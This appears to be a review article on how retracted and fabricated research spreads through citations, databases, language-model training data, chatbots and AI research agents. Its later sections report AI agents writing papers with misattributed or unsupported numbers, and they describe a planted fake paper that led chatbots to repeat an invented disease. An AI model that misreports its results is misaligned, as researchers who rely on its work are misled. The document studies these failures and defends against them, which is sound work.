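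Suppose earlier citers write a share q of a paper's future citations, and the email prevents a fraction e of those. Total citations then fall by q × e. Neither q nor e is known, but if q were 20% and e were 25%, the fall would be only 5%, about the smallest the trial could rule out. The emails could therefore have changed many recipients' behaviour without visibly affecting the total.

Other features of the trial could also have hidden an effect. Three months is shorter than the usual delay between submission and publication at many medical journals, so some authors had probably submitted their articles before receiving an email. An author warned about one retracted paper might have checked her other references, which would have reduced citations in the comparison group too. DeVito and colleagues suggest that warnings in reference software, which would reach both groups, may already be having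 an effect. They plan to follow the papers for longer.

In Avenell's trial, by contrast, the right people received detailed information about their own papers, and most still did nothing. Some gave reasons in their replies. For 12 publications, the correspondents thought the retracted trials had little or no effect on their conclusions, although Avenell's team judged the likely effect substantial for three of them. For five publications, they said the work was too old to bother with, but other researchers were still citing four of the five in 2021. For three, they said they lacked the resources to repeat the analysis. For another three, they said the retractions had come after publication, but in two of these cases journals had retracted some of the trials two to five months before the paper was submitted or appeared online.

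A correction takes weeks of work and draws attention to a weakness in the author's paper, while most of the benefit goes to other people. It was also unclear who was responsible for making corrections. Four authors asked what they should do, and the team told them that no official guidance existed. One editor did not think he had any responsibility for a paper that cited retracted work. The contact author of a guideline with more than 1,500 citations asked to be taken off the team's mailing list.

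There is no sign that authors gave priority to the corrections patients needed most. They took public action on five of the 44 publications that the team emailed about and whose findings would probably change (11%), and on four of the other 42 (10%). These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

Journals control their web pages, so they could have acted without waiting for authors. Two of the uncorrected papers were in journals that had retracted one of the Sato trials. One of these journals had retracted the trial before it published the paper that relied on that trial, so its staff evidently did not check the manuscript's references against the journal's own retractions.

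Avenell's team therefore proposed that publishers put a visible mark on any review or guideline that used a retracted study, and leave it there until the authors explain how the retraction affects their findings. Cochrane already does something similar for its own reviews. The mark would not correct the result, but readers would see it even if the authors had retired or did not reply. It could lead readers to distrust a sound review in which the retracted study hardly mattered, so it would need careful wording.

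### A common standard for notices

Automatically marking retracted papers requires reliable records of what journals have retracted. In 2020, Schneider, Woods and colleagues brought together 70 people, including publishers, librarians, editors and researchers, in online workshops. Participants disagreed about whether their goal was to clean up the literature or reform science as a whole, but the resulting report called for an industry-wide system for sharing consistent, timely information about retractions. Its proposals helped lead to the recommendations that NISO published in 2024.

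Under the NISO recommendations, a publisher gives the retraction notice its own permanent identifier and links the notice and the paper to each other. It also adds "RETRACTED" to the start of the paper's title and sends the revised record to the databases. The title is a good place for the warning because almost every catalogue, search engine and reference program copies it. Suelzer and colleagues had proposed the same change to titles after seeing how differently the databases handled the 150 papers they studied.

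The standard should mainly help notices reach readers sooner. It doesn't make editors investigate faster or require authors to correct papers that relied on the result. It is voluntary, and there is little evidence so far about how many publishers follow it or whether citations have fallen where they do. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, a later article from the workshop project, notes that only three of the main citation styles have explicit rules for citing a retracted paper, so an author who wants to include a warning may not know where to put it.

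### Open data and automatic warnings

A tool that warns authors also needs a list of retractions it may legally use. Schneider, Woods and colleagues describe how the start-up scite built a tool to check manuscripts for retracted references during submission. Because of licensing restrictions, the company expected to lose the Retraction Watch data in September 2021 and have to rely on less complete sources. Crossref acquired the database two years later and made the data free for anyone to use.

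In a comparison across nine medical disciplines, the Retraction Watch database had 92.8% of the known retractions, PubMed had 86.3% and the Web of Science had 83.6%. A tool that relied on PubMed alone would therefore miss about one retraction in seven, while one that used the Retraction Watch data would miss about one in 14. But a separate check of 35 retracted articles in general medical journals found at least one error in the Retraction Watch records for 16 of them, more than in either of the other two databases. Some errors, such as the wrong country for an author, would not stop a warning from appearing.

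*Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* notes that the reference programs Zotero, EndNote and Papers all use the Retraction Watch data. A retraction warning can appear years after a researcher downloaded the paper, and it comes while she is writing, when she can remove the reference in a few seconds.

These warnings depend on the program recognising the paper. A Retraction Watch reader described importing 47 retracted articles in bulk from the Web of Science without triggering EndNote's alert. That is a single report, but it shows how a warning could fail even when the database and the program both have the right information. No randomised trial has tested whether such alerts reduce citations of retracted work. A comparison of users and non-users would be hard to interpret, because people who choose a program with alerts may already be more careful.

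Publishers can make the same check when an author submits a manuscript, which would cover authors who don't use a reference program. Another tool, RedacTek, checks the references of a manuscript's references, down to three levels. It could in principle find a claim that reached an author through a review, but the Matsuyama case suggests that it would raise many false alarms, and a person would still have to read the passages.

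### Checking papers already in print

Warnings to authors don't fix articles that are already published. To check those, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, built the *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector*. It searches for articles that cite retracted, removed or withdrawn papers, papers under an expression of concern, or papers that his other software has flagged as suspicious. Volunteers then read the articles and post confirmed problems on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers.

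Cabanac had used the tool to flag more than 1,700 papers that relied on retracted work, according to Academica's *Researchers build tools to identify the research papers built on retracted studies*, a summary of a *Nature* article. Some of the authors were grateful to hear about the retractions, but others felt he was casting needless doubt on their research. That complaint has some basis, since most citations to retracted papers are passing mentions. The tool can find many papers that may need correcting, but the count doesn't show how many of them were then corrected by journals. Avenell's trial suggests that a comment on PubPeer may not be enough to prompt a correction.

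All these tools start from a notice or some other public flag, so they can't help during the years before anyone raises a concern. Until then, a reviewer who wants to keep an invented trial out of a meta-analysis has to judge the trial herself. The usual methods of rating trials are poorly suited to this. Reviewers use them to check whether the researchers assigned patients at random and kept them unaware of their treatment, and someone who invents a trial can claim to have done both.

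Of the 88 reviews and guidelines in Avenell's trial, 42 had formally rated the quality of the retracted trials they used, and none reported any concern about whether the trials were genuine. Where the reviewers had assessed the risk of bias, they rated most of the trials as low risk in most categories.

*Introducing INSPECT-SR*, by Antoniou, Bero and colleagues, presents a tool designed to fill this gap. Reviewers use it to check whether a trial has any notices against it, whether its registration and ethical approval are in order, whether its text and figures show signs of copying, and whether its numbers are possible. They then judge how far they trust the trial before deciding whether to pool it. These checks should reveal problems such as Sato's improbably fast recruitment.

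The developers tried a longer list of checks on the 95 Cochrane trials mentioned earlier. Assessors had concerns about 30 of the trials, but journals had flagged only two of those. The checks can therefore raise doubts long before a journal does, but nobody knows how many of the other 28 trials are false. A reviewer who left out every doubtful trial would lose some honest ones with poor records, and a careful fabricator's trial could still pass. The checks also take time, especially in a review with dozens of trials, and some need statistical skill or an answer from the trial's authors.

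## What language models do with retracted papers

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug may receive a retracted result without seeing the paper, its title or any notice attached to it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn to predict the next words of a text from an enormous number of examples. A retracted paper can affect a model's answer through the training corpus, the text the model learned from, or through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents after someone asks a question and bases its answer on them.

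If a language model's training corpus contains a fabricated trial in which a drug prevents fractures, training on that text makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the claim. The retraction notice is a separate document and may not be in the corpus. If it is, it probably gives the paper's title and the reason for the retraction without restating the findings, so it may do little to weaken what the model learned from the trial. A notice published after the developer collected the corpus can't affect what the model learns from that corpus. Removing the trial would still leave the later papers that repeated its result, most of which wouldn't mention the retraction.

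Retrieval can in principle find a notice published yesterday, but here too the warning may not reach the model. The system ranks documents by how closely they match the question, and a question about the drug will usually match the trial's abstract better than a short notice. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which retrieval software looks for text relevant to the question, while a scientist also needs to know how well the claim has held up. The database may also hold an unlabelled copy of the paper, or the software may drop the label when it passes the text to the model.

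### Retracted papers in a training corpus

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to study open collections. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) counts the retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023. peS2o is part of Dolma, a larger open corpus for training language models. Gracia preregistered the study, recording his methods and predictions before running each step.

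He searched peS2o for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found 12,651 matches. In a sample of 150 matches, 145 were correct, which gives an estimate of

12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

retracted papers in the corpus. That is about a third of the papers he looked for, and the share was nearly half in health and biology. For 115 of the 145 correct matches (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. If the sample is representative, peS2o contains roughly 9,700 retracted papers without any warning. The journals had retracted all of them before the institute released the collection, so a check against a list of retractions could have caught most of them.

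The retraction notices cited falsified or fabricated data for only 7% of the matched papers, or nearly 900. They cited paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22% and duplicated or manipulated images for 17%, and some of those papers probably contain invented data too. Another 10% were duplicate publications, whose results may be sound.

Finding a paper in a corpus doesn't show that a model absorbed its claims. Gracia tested a similar question using European Union law. The EU publishes corrections to its laws, called corrigenda, but a legal training dataset still had the uncorrected wording in 95.5% of the cases he could test. He then compared a model trained on a collection that included this dataset with the general model it was built from. He had predicted that the legal model would favour the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often. It favoured that wording in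 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The errors in the dataset therefore had no visible effect on that model. A single wrong figure in a regulation may have too little influence to detect, and a fraudulent result that hundreds of later papers repeated might have more, but this is a guess that the comparison does not support.

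The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic's AI model Claude did all the readings and most of the checks, so it could have repeated its own mistakes. The only human reviewer, a law student, looked at examples from the legal part. Six quality controls failed, including the first check of the retracted-paper matches, in which only 25 of 30 were correct. Gracia reported the failures and then measured the error rate on the larger sample of 150. He is also a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool he used and knowledge software for businesses, so he has a commercial interest in showing that training data contain uncorrected errors. The count of about 12,200 is probably more reliable than the 79%, because matching titles requires less judgement than deciding whether anything in a corpus mentions a retraction.

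### Publishers' licences to AI companies

Developers can also buy access to papers. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million agreement that gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for training AI. Informa expected more than $75 million in AI-related revenue that year. Wiley and other publishers have made similar deals.

Critics argue that these deals feed retracted papers directly into training. Publishers keep retracted papers in their archives, and Informa disclosed no plan to filter them out before the transfer. Filtering would cost money and leave the publisher with less to sell. Librarians and publishers have built warnings for human readers, such as labels in databases, but these do nothing when a company receives an archive in bulk. *Artificial intelligence and retracted science* adds that if a journal retracts a paper after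 a model has trained on it, the developer cannot remove the content from the model.

Retracted papers do stay in the archives, as the critics say, but the rest of their argument is weaker. The terms of publishers' deals with AI companies are mostly private, so a publisher that hasn't announced a filter may still use one. The AI company could also remove the papers itself, using the Retraction Watch data that Crossref provides for free. Publishers also seem to have little financial motive to leave retracted papers in, because these are such a small share of what journals publish that removing them would hardly shrink an archive.

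A licensed archive could have an advantage over text collected from the web, because a complete archive should include the journals' retraction notices. A collection of free copies might include a paper but not its notice. Even with both, the model might still fail to connect the notice to the paper.

A chatbot that repeats a retracted claim could have learned it from a free copy of the paper, a newspaper or a later review, so the repetition doesn't show that a licence was responsible. To test the argument, somebody would have to examine a licensed dataset the way Gracia examined peS2o.

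Slow retraction is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on filters. An archive that a publisher hands over today will probably contain papers on invented trials that no journal has retracted yet, and even a filter that caught every retracted paper would let them through.

### Models answering from memory

The clearest tests of what models learn about retractions use models that cannot search the web. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in September 2024. They chose 217 problematic papers that had received heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, which gave the model the best chance to have learned about the problems. Journals had retracted 173 of the papers, and most of the others had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism.

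The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the paper's quality by the standards of Britain's national research assessment. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating fell between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The age of the training data can't explain this, because only eight of the papers first drew serious criticism after the model's October 2023 cutoff.

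The researchers never asked the model whether a journal had retracted the paper, so the fact that it didn't mention any retractions doesn't prove that it had learned nothing about them. But anyone using the model to judge research would have wanted to know about them.

Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. Two-thirds of the 610 answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research. Only 1% described it as false, though another 22% described it as unproven or lacking support. The answers were more cautious about public health, and three of the five claims that all ten answers expressed doubt about concerned Covid-19.

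We can't treat the two-thirds as an error rate, because a retracted claim may still be true and the researchers had no comparison group of claims from sound papers. But the model affirmed at least one claim that was certainly false. It named *Acinonyx kurteni* as the earliest known cheetah, although the species is known only from a forged fossil. The paper that made the claim was retracted in 2012, more than a decade before the test.

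In a follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) took the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023 and asked three models whether each had been retracted. All three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and he ran them offline. DeepSeek R1 failed to identify the paper as retracted in 88% of cases, Google's Gemma 3 in 84% and OpenAI's GPT OSS in 82%.

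The reason given in many of the wrong answers was that the title and abstract showed no sign of a retraction, so the models may have been checking the supplied text instead of drawing on their training. But all three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would have produced less than one such overlap. Training had evidently left some trace of the most famous retractions. The explanations were still unreliable and often gave the wrong journal or a made-up reason for the retraction.

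When Thelwall gave the models titles and abstracts of papers that had not been retracted, they wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of 48,831 usable answers. Even this low rate matters, because retracted papers are rare. Averaged over the three models, Thelwall's results imply that in a library of 100,000 papers, 200 of them retracted, a model would correctly flag about 30 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 57 sound papers. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false. The real performance would probably be worse, since the test used famous retractions.

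### Chatbots and research tools

Many chatbots can now search the web, which should help them identify retracted papers. Konradin Metze, of the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which papers had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, whose trials had made starch solutions look safer in meta-analyses, and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. The remaining 32 were by other researchers named J. Boldt.

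The 21 chatbots tested found, on average, fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's intact papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other authors named Boldt. This suggests that some answers depended on the author's notoriety rather than the paper's status. Metze's team repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later and got different answers, including vague ones such as "worth double-checking". Some of the chatbots, such as Microsoft Copilot, are tied to a search engine, so the averages may mix searching with recall.

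In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. Naming the retracted paper was correct, but the chatbot should also have warned the user about the retraction. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in 47. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers, according to the study's table, and mentioned the retraction in 32. The study's text also gives a figure of 53 for Grok 3, so its results are less certain. DeepSeek-v3 found only one of the papers and invented references in 82 of its answers.

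GPT-4o therefore did much better than GPT-4o mini had in Thelwall's first test. ChatGPT supplied links in part of Yao's test, which suggests it could search the web. The question also pointed it to one specific paper, which made it more likely to find the notice.

Tools designed for researchers did no better. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes how journalists tested four of them in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions.

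The broadest comparison is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues. Between June and September 2025, they tested the free versions of nine tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five very recent retractions. They asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

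| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it had been retracted counted as wrong, and one wrong answer out of five was enough to fail a paper. But a tool could pass the overview questions simply by not finding the paper, so a low number in the last column does not always mean the tool detected the retraction. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little.

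Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because several rely on their own databases, which may not receive regular updates from services such as PubMed. A general chatbot that searches the web is more likely to find a retraction notice or a news report.

All these tests used models that are now old. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 and Grok 3 from February 2025, and Labenbacher's team used Claude 3.5. Even ChatGPT 5, the best performer in their test, came out in August 2025. The results show how free tools behaved in 2025, but not how often current models with web access miss a retraction.

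### Where searching tools lose the warning

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, examined individual answers to see where the retraction warning disappeared. He first tried a notorious retracted paper about mentoring in science. Several tools mentioned the retraction, and some may have drawn that information from other articles about the case. His follow-up, *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, used a 2020 paper that had attracted almost no discussion when its journal retracted it.

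Ai2 ScholarQA described the retraction of the notorious paper but summarised the obscure one without any warning. Undermind, another research tool, missed the notorious paper's retraction but caught the obscure paper's, because its record of the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. The deep-research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web at length, found both retractions. For the obscure paper they relied on a post by Retraction Watch, so they might have missed a retraction that nobody had written about.

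In two other tools, scite and Primo, the search pages labelled a paper as retracted, but the AI assistants summarised it without saying so. A reader who saw only the summary would have received no warning, even though the retraction was recorded in the company's own database.

Tay tried each tool on only one or two papers, so his results show how the tools can fail but not how often. The results fit the pattern in human citations, where authors are much more likely to acknowledge a retraction if the case is famous. Most retracted papers are obscure, so tests on the best-known cases probably make the tools look better than they are.

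### Whether labels solve the problem

If models miss retractions mainly because nobody gives them the notice, attaching it to the text should help. Gracia tested a version of this idea, again with EU law instead of scientific papers. He showed five models 59 pairs of passages, each with the original wording and the official correction, and asked which was correct and applicable. He showed every pair in both orders.

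Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage in 53% of cases, hardly better than guessing. Naming the law made no difference. The four larger models picked whichever passage came second 82% to 95% of the time. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose the corrected one in 99–100% of cases, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so in only 65%.

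This was an easy test, as Gracia acknowledges, because the label practically gave away the answer. It also differs from the case of a retracted paper, which usually has no corrected version beside it. The model has to identify the result as unreliable and alert the user. Gracia put his labels in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, so the test doesn't show what labels in a training corpus would do.

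Thelwall and colleagues accidentally gave GPT-4o mini two retraction notices in place of abstracts. The model scored them 1.01 and 1.13, while most of the other papers scored between 3 and 4. Two cases prove very little, and a notice would look like poor research even to a model that didn't understand it. Still, the model did respond to the notices it was shown, though it never mentioned a retraction from memory.

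Tay's experiments show why a label may not be enough. He uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked for a summary. The responses from OpenAI's o3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no warning, although o3 could search the web. The software that extracts text from a PDF may have lost the stamp, or the models may have kept to the task of summarising. Gracia had asked his models directly which version applied, but someone who wants a summary usually has no reason to ask about retractions.

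Tay therefore recommends that developers rely less on the model. A tool could look up every paper's identifier in the Retraction Watch data and exclude retracted papers by default, as Scopus AI does. If a historian wanted to include them, the tool could give the model the full retraction notice and use ordinary software to add a warning to each citation. It could run the same check on an uploaded PDF, even if the PDF isn't stamped as retracted.

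Consensus has added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When MIT Technology Review repeated its test in August 2025, after the change, the number of retracted papers in Consensus's answers had fallen from 18 to 5. Elicit removes papers that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, marks as retracted. In Gracia's study, OpenAlex had marked 392 of 397 randomly sampled retracted papers, so a tool that checked it consistently should now catch nearly all the retractions on the public lists.

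## How fabricated results from AI research agents could spread

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research by itself, such as running experiments and writing the paper. Most are language models that can use tools and work through a task in a loop. If one agent reports a result it never obtained and a second agent builds on it, the second agent's paper will be unreliable for the same reason as a review that pooled data from an invented trial. Researchers have measured how often agents' papers contain unsupported results and how many invented references appear in the scientific literature. Much less is known about how far a false result spreads between agents, so most claims about that are conjecture.

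### Results that the agents' files do not support

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tested on MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for open-ended machine-learning research, produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases the benchmark's creators inspected. Those agents ran on models that are now out of date, so the figure may not apply to current ones.

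In a newer test, *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared the 135 resulting papers with the agents' code and files. Only 21 papers passed its integrity check. The best agent had 11 of its 15 papers pass, and six agents had none.

A paper that failed any one criterion failed the whole check. Typical faults were claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine. Papers almost never failed the criteria meant to catch outright cheating, such as writing the desired result directly into the code.

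To find out whether the agents had invented their unsupported numbers, Alfaqeeh's team took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right result, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 were missing. Some of those six may be inventions, but others were quotations from earlier papers or figures the agent had probably calculated and not saved.

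The 47 misattributed numbers make up 89% of the unsupported ones, or 81% after correcting for how the team chose its sample. The table gives some examples.

| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| The error of the new method | The standard deviation of the error in a different experiment |
| The accuracy of the new method | The older method used for comparison |
| An average over three runs | A single run |
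| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

An agent that reports the older method's accuracy as its own has reported a result it never obtained, even though the number is genuine. This misleads anyone who builds on the paper as badly as an invented number would. The difference between copied and invented numbers matters mainly for detection, because a program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would accept between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones.

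The pass rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh's team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. The top agent in the original test apparently ran on the same model as the original judge, which could have biased the grading in its favour. But Claude Opus 5.5 also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so this bias probably doesn't explain their lead.

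Human authors misreport numbers too. Statcheck, a program that recalculates the p-values in psychology papers, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. Many human papers would probably fail a check as strict as the one in *Into the Unknown*, although statcheck's figure isn't directly comparable with the agents' failure rate.

Agents don't always exaggerate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The researchers read the agents' code and the records of their model calls, and were surprised to find that the agents had dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to show how common this is, and some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early.

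### Invented references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched large research catalogues for each cited title, then looked up the unmatched ones on Google Scholar. Most of the papers presumably had human authors, some of whom used language models to help with the writing.

A reference can go unmatched because its title is garbled or its source is obscure, and this happened before language models existed. The team therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before late 2022, and counted the excess as invented.

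| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method estimates this total without identifying which unmatched references are invented. Zhao's team considers the total conservative because they looked only for titles that don't exist, and the four collections cover only part of the literature.

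Most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, so a reviewer who spot-checked two or three would probably find nothing wrong. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Specialist reviewers also miss invented references. The detection company GPTZero found 100 of them in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), it found more than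 50 others in submissions to another conference, ICLR, and some of the affected papers had average review scores of 8 out of 10.

An invented reference can make a claim look better supported than it is, and other authors can copy it, but it has no data to pool in a meta-analysis. The audit may have missed the invented references that authors copied most often, because Zhao's team accepted an unmatched title as genuine if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it.

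### How a false result could pass between agents

Fabricated results could spread most directly through an archive that agents both read and write to. AgentRxiv, which Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor introduced in 2025, is a server where groups of agents upload their reports and search other groups' reports. It is meant to let agents build on earlier findings, so an agent could also build on a false one.

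Agents can also find one another's work on the open web. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a broad subject and told them to make correct and useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They released everything unedited, as it stood on 25 September 2026.

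A computer has checked some of the proofs in that collection step by step, but people have not yet reviewed all of the rest. An agent that retrieves a single document from the collection may not be able to tell whether the result has been checked.

People already build on machine-written results before review is finished. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the first two papers to study the construction took it as stated without checking the proof. A computer had already checked every step in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, so building on the result was less risky than building on an unchecked experiment. But mathematicians were still reviewing whether the statement in Lean matched the claim in the announcement. If it doesn't, the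 two later papers may need revising. OpenAI has also said that the same model resolved more than 100 other open problems, though it had not published those results when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote.

A third route is training, since a model trained on agents' papers may repeat a false claim without citing anything. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that help to improve themselves, found that training on a model's own output works where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, but less well where it can't. One known failure is model collapse, in which models trained on their own output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

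Model collapse is only indirect evidence about fabricated results, because it is a general loss of variety rather than the survival of one false claim. Gracia's test of a legal model, described in the previous section, found no visible effect from errors in the model's training data. A false claim could affect models more if hundreds of agents' papers in the training data repeated it, but nobody has shown this.

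### The invented disease

Researchers can study these routes by planting a false paper and seeing where its claim turns up. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to blue light from screens. The team uploaded two fake papers about it to a preprint server.

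The papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, were obviously fake to anyone who read them closely. Their authors and affiliations did not exist, and they credited funding to the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" and the "Galactic Triad", according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. Yet ChatGPT could suggest bixonimania to people who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, Smithsonian Magazine reported. Several other popular chatbots did the same, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

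The claim also reached the journal *Cureus*, which published a paper citing the planted preprints and later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a website for nurses. The paper's authors probably hadn't read the preprints carefully, if at all. They may have got the reference from a chatbot or from an ordinary search.

The invented name made the claim easy to trace, since every mention of bixonimania had to come from the team's own material. It also made the test unusually easy for chatbots to fail, because they would have found few other sources on bixonimania. A chatbot looking up a false claim about a common drug would also find genuine trials. The experiment therefore shows that a planted paper can affect chatbots' answers, but not how often a more ordinary false result would do so.

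It also doesn't show contamination between research agents, because the chatbots were answering questions, not writing papers for other agents to use. Researchers could run a closer test by putting a few false papers in a closed archive, letting agents do several rounds of research, and counting how many later papers relied on the false ones. They could repeat the test with retraction notices attached. Using a closed archive would also avoid the risk of misleading patients, which is a serious objection to planting fake medical papers in public.

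### The arithmetic of false inputs

Suppose 5% of earlier papers contain a false result, and an agent writes a new paper that relies on 10 of them. If the false papers are scattered at random, the chance that the new paper relies on at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If a check removes four-fifths of the false papers and none of the sound ones, about 1% of the remaining papers are false, and the chance that a new paper relies on at least one of them falls to about 10%. False results may cluster in particular subjects, in which case fewer papers would be affected but some would have several false inputs. The calculation counts only papers that the agent relies on, not passing mentions, which make up most references.

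A false input doesn't always make the new paper's own result false. Let c be the chance that it does. Suppose agents write one generation of papers after another, each relying on 10 papers from the generation before, and 5% of new papers are false for unrelated reasons. The false share, f, settles at the level where

f = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − cf)¹⁰.

If c is 1 in 20, f settles at about 9%. If c is 1 in 10, f settles at about 30%, because each false paper then leads to roughly one more, which is the threshold in the branching model described earlier. Checking the inputs as before would lower the 30% to about 6%. Nobody has measured c for research agents, so these figures only show how sensitive f is to c.

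#### Why a second checker may add little

The benefit of adding more checkers depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each checker misses one in five false papers. If their mistakes are unrelated, two checkers together will miss only one in 25. If they are copies of the same model, with the same instructions and evidence, the second may miss exactly the papers that the first missed.

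The middle column shows a case between these extremes, in which three-quarters of the false papers that the first checker misses cannot be detected by any of the others. The figures in the table give the chance that a paper relying on 10 earlier ones has at least one false input.

| Number of checkers | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
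| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Three | 0.4% | 8% | 10% |

If AI checkers mostly make the same mistakes, a hundred of them would do hardly better than two. They could even do harm if people took a hundred approvals as strong evidence. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) lists freedom from confirmation bias among the advantages of AI in science and the compounding of systematic errors among the risks. But copies of one model could share a bias as thoroughly as any group of scientists.

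Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran a small test of checkers that work differently. They wrote a program that looks for each of the paper's numbers in the agent's result files and compares the words around it in both places. To guard against coincidence, the program also checks whether slightly altered numbers would match as well. They compared it with Claude Opus 5.5, which read the same passages and possible sources as the human labellers.

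The model wrongly accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. On the 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, 35 had no proper source. The program wrongly accepted 6 of these and the model 11. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have accepted about

6 × 11 / 35 ≈ 1.9

of the same numbers. In fact they both accepted only one. This is too few to prove that their mistakes are unrelated, but it suggests that a simple program and a language model complement each other well.

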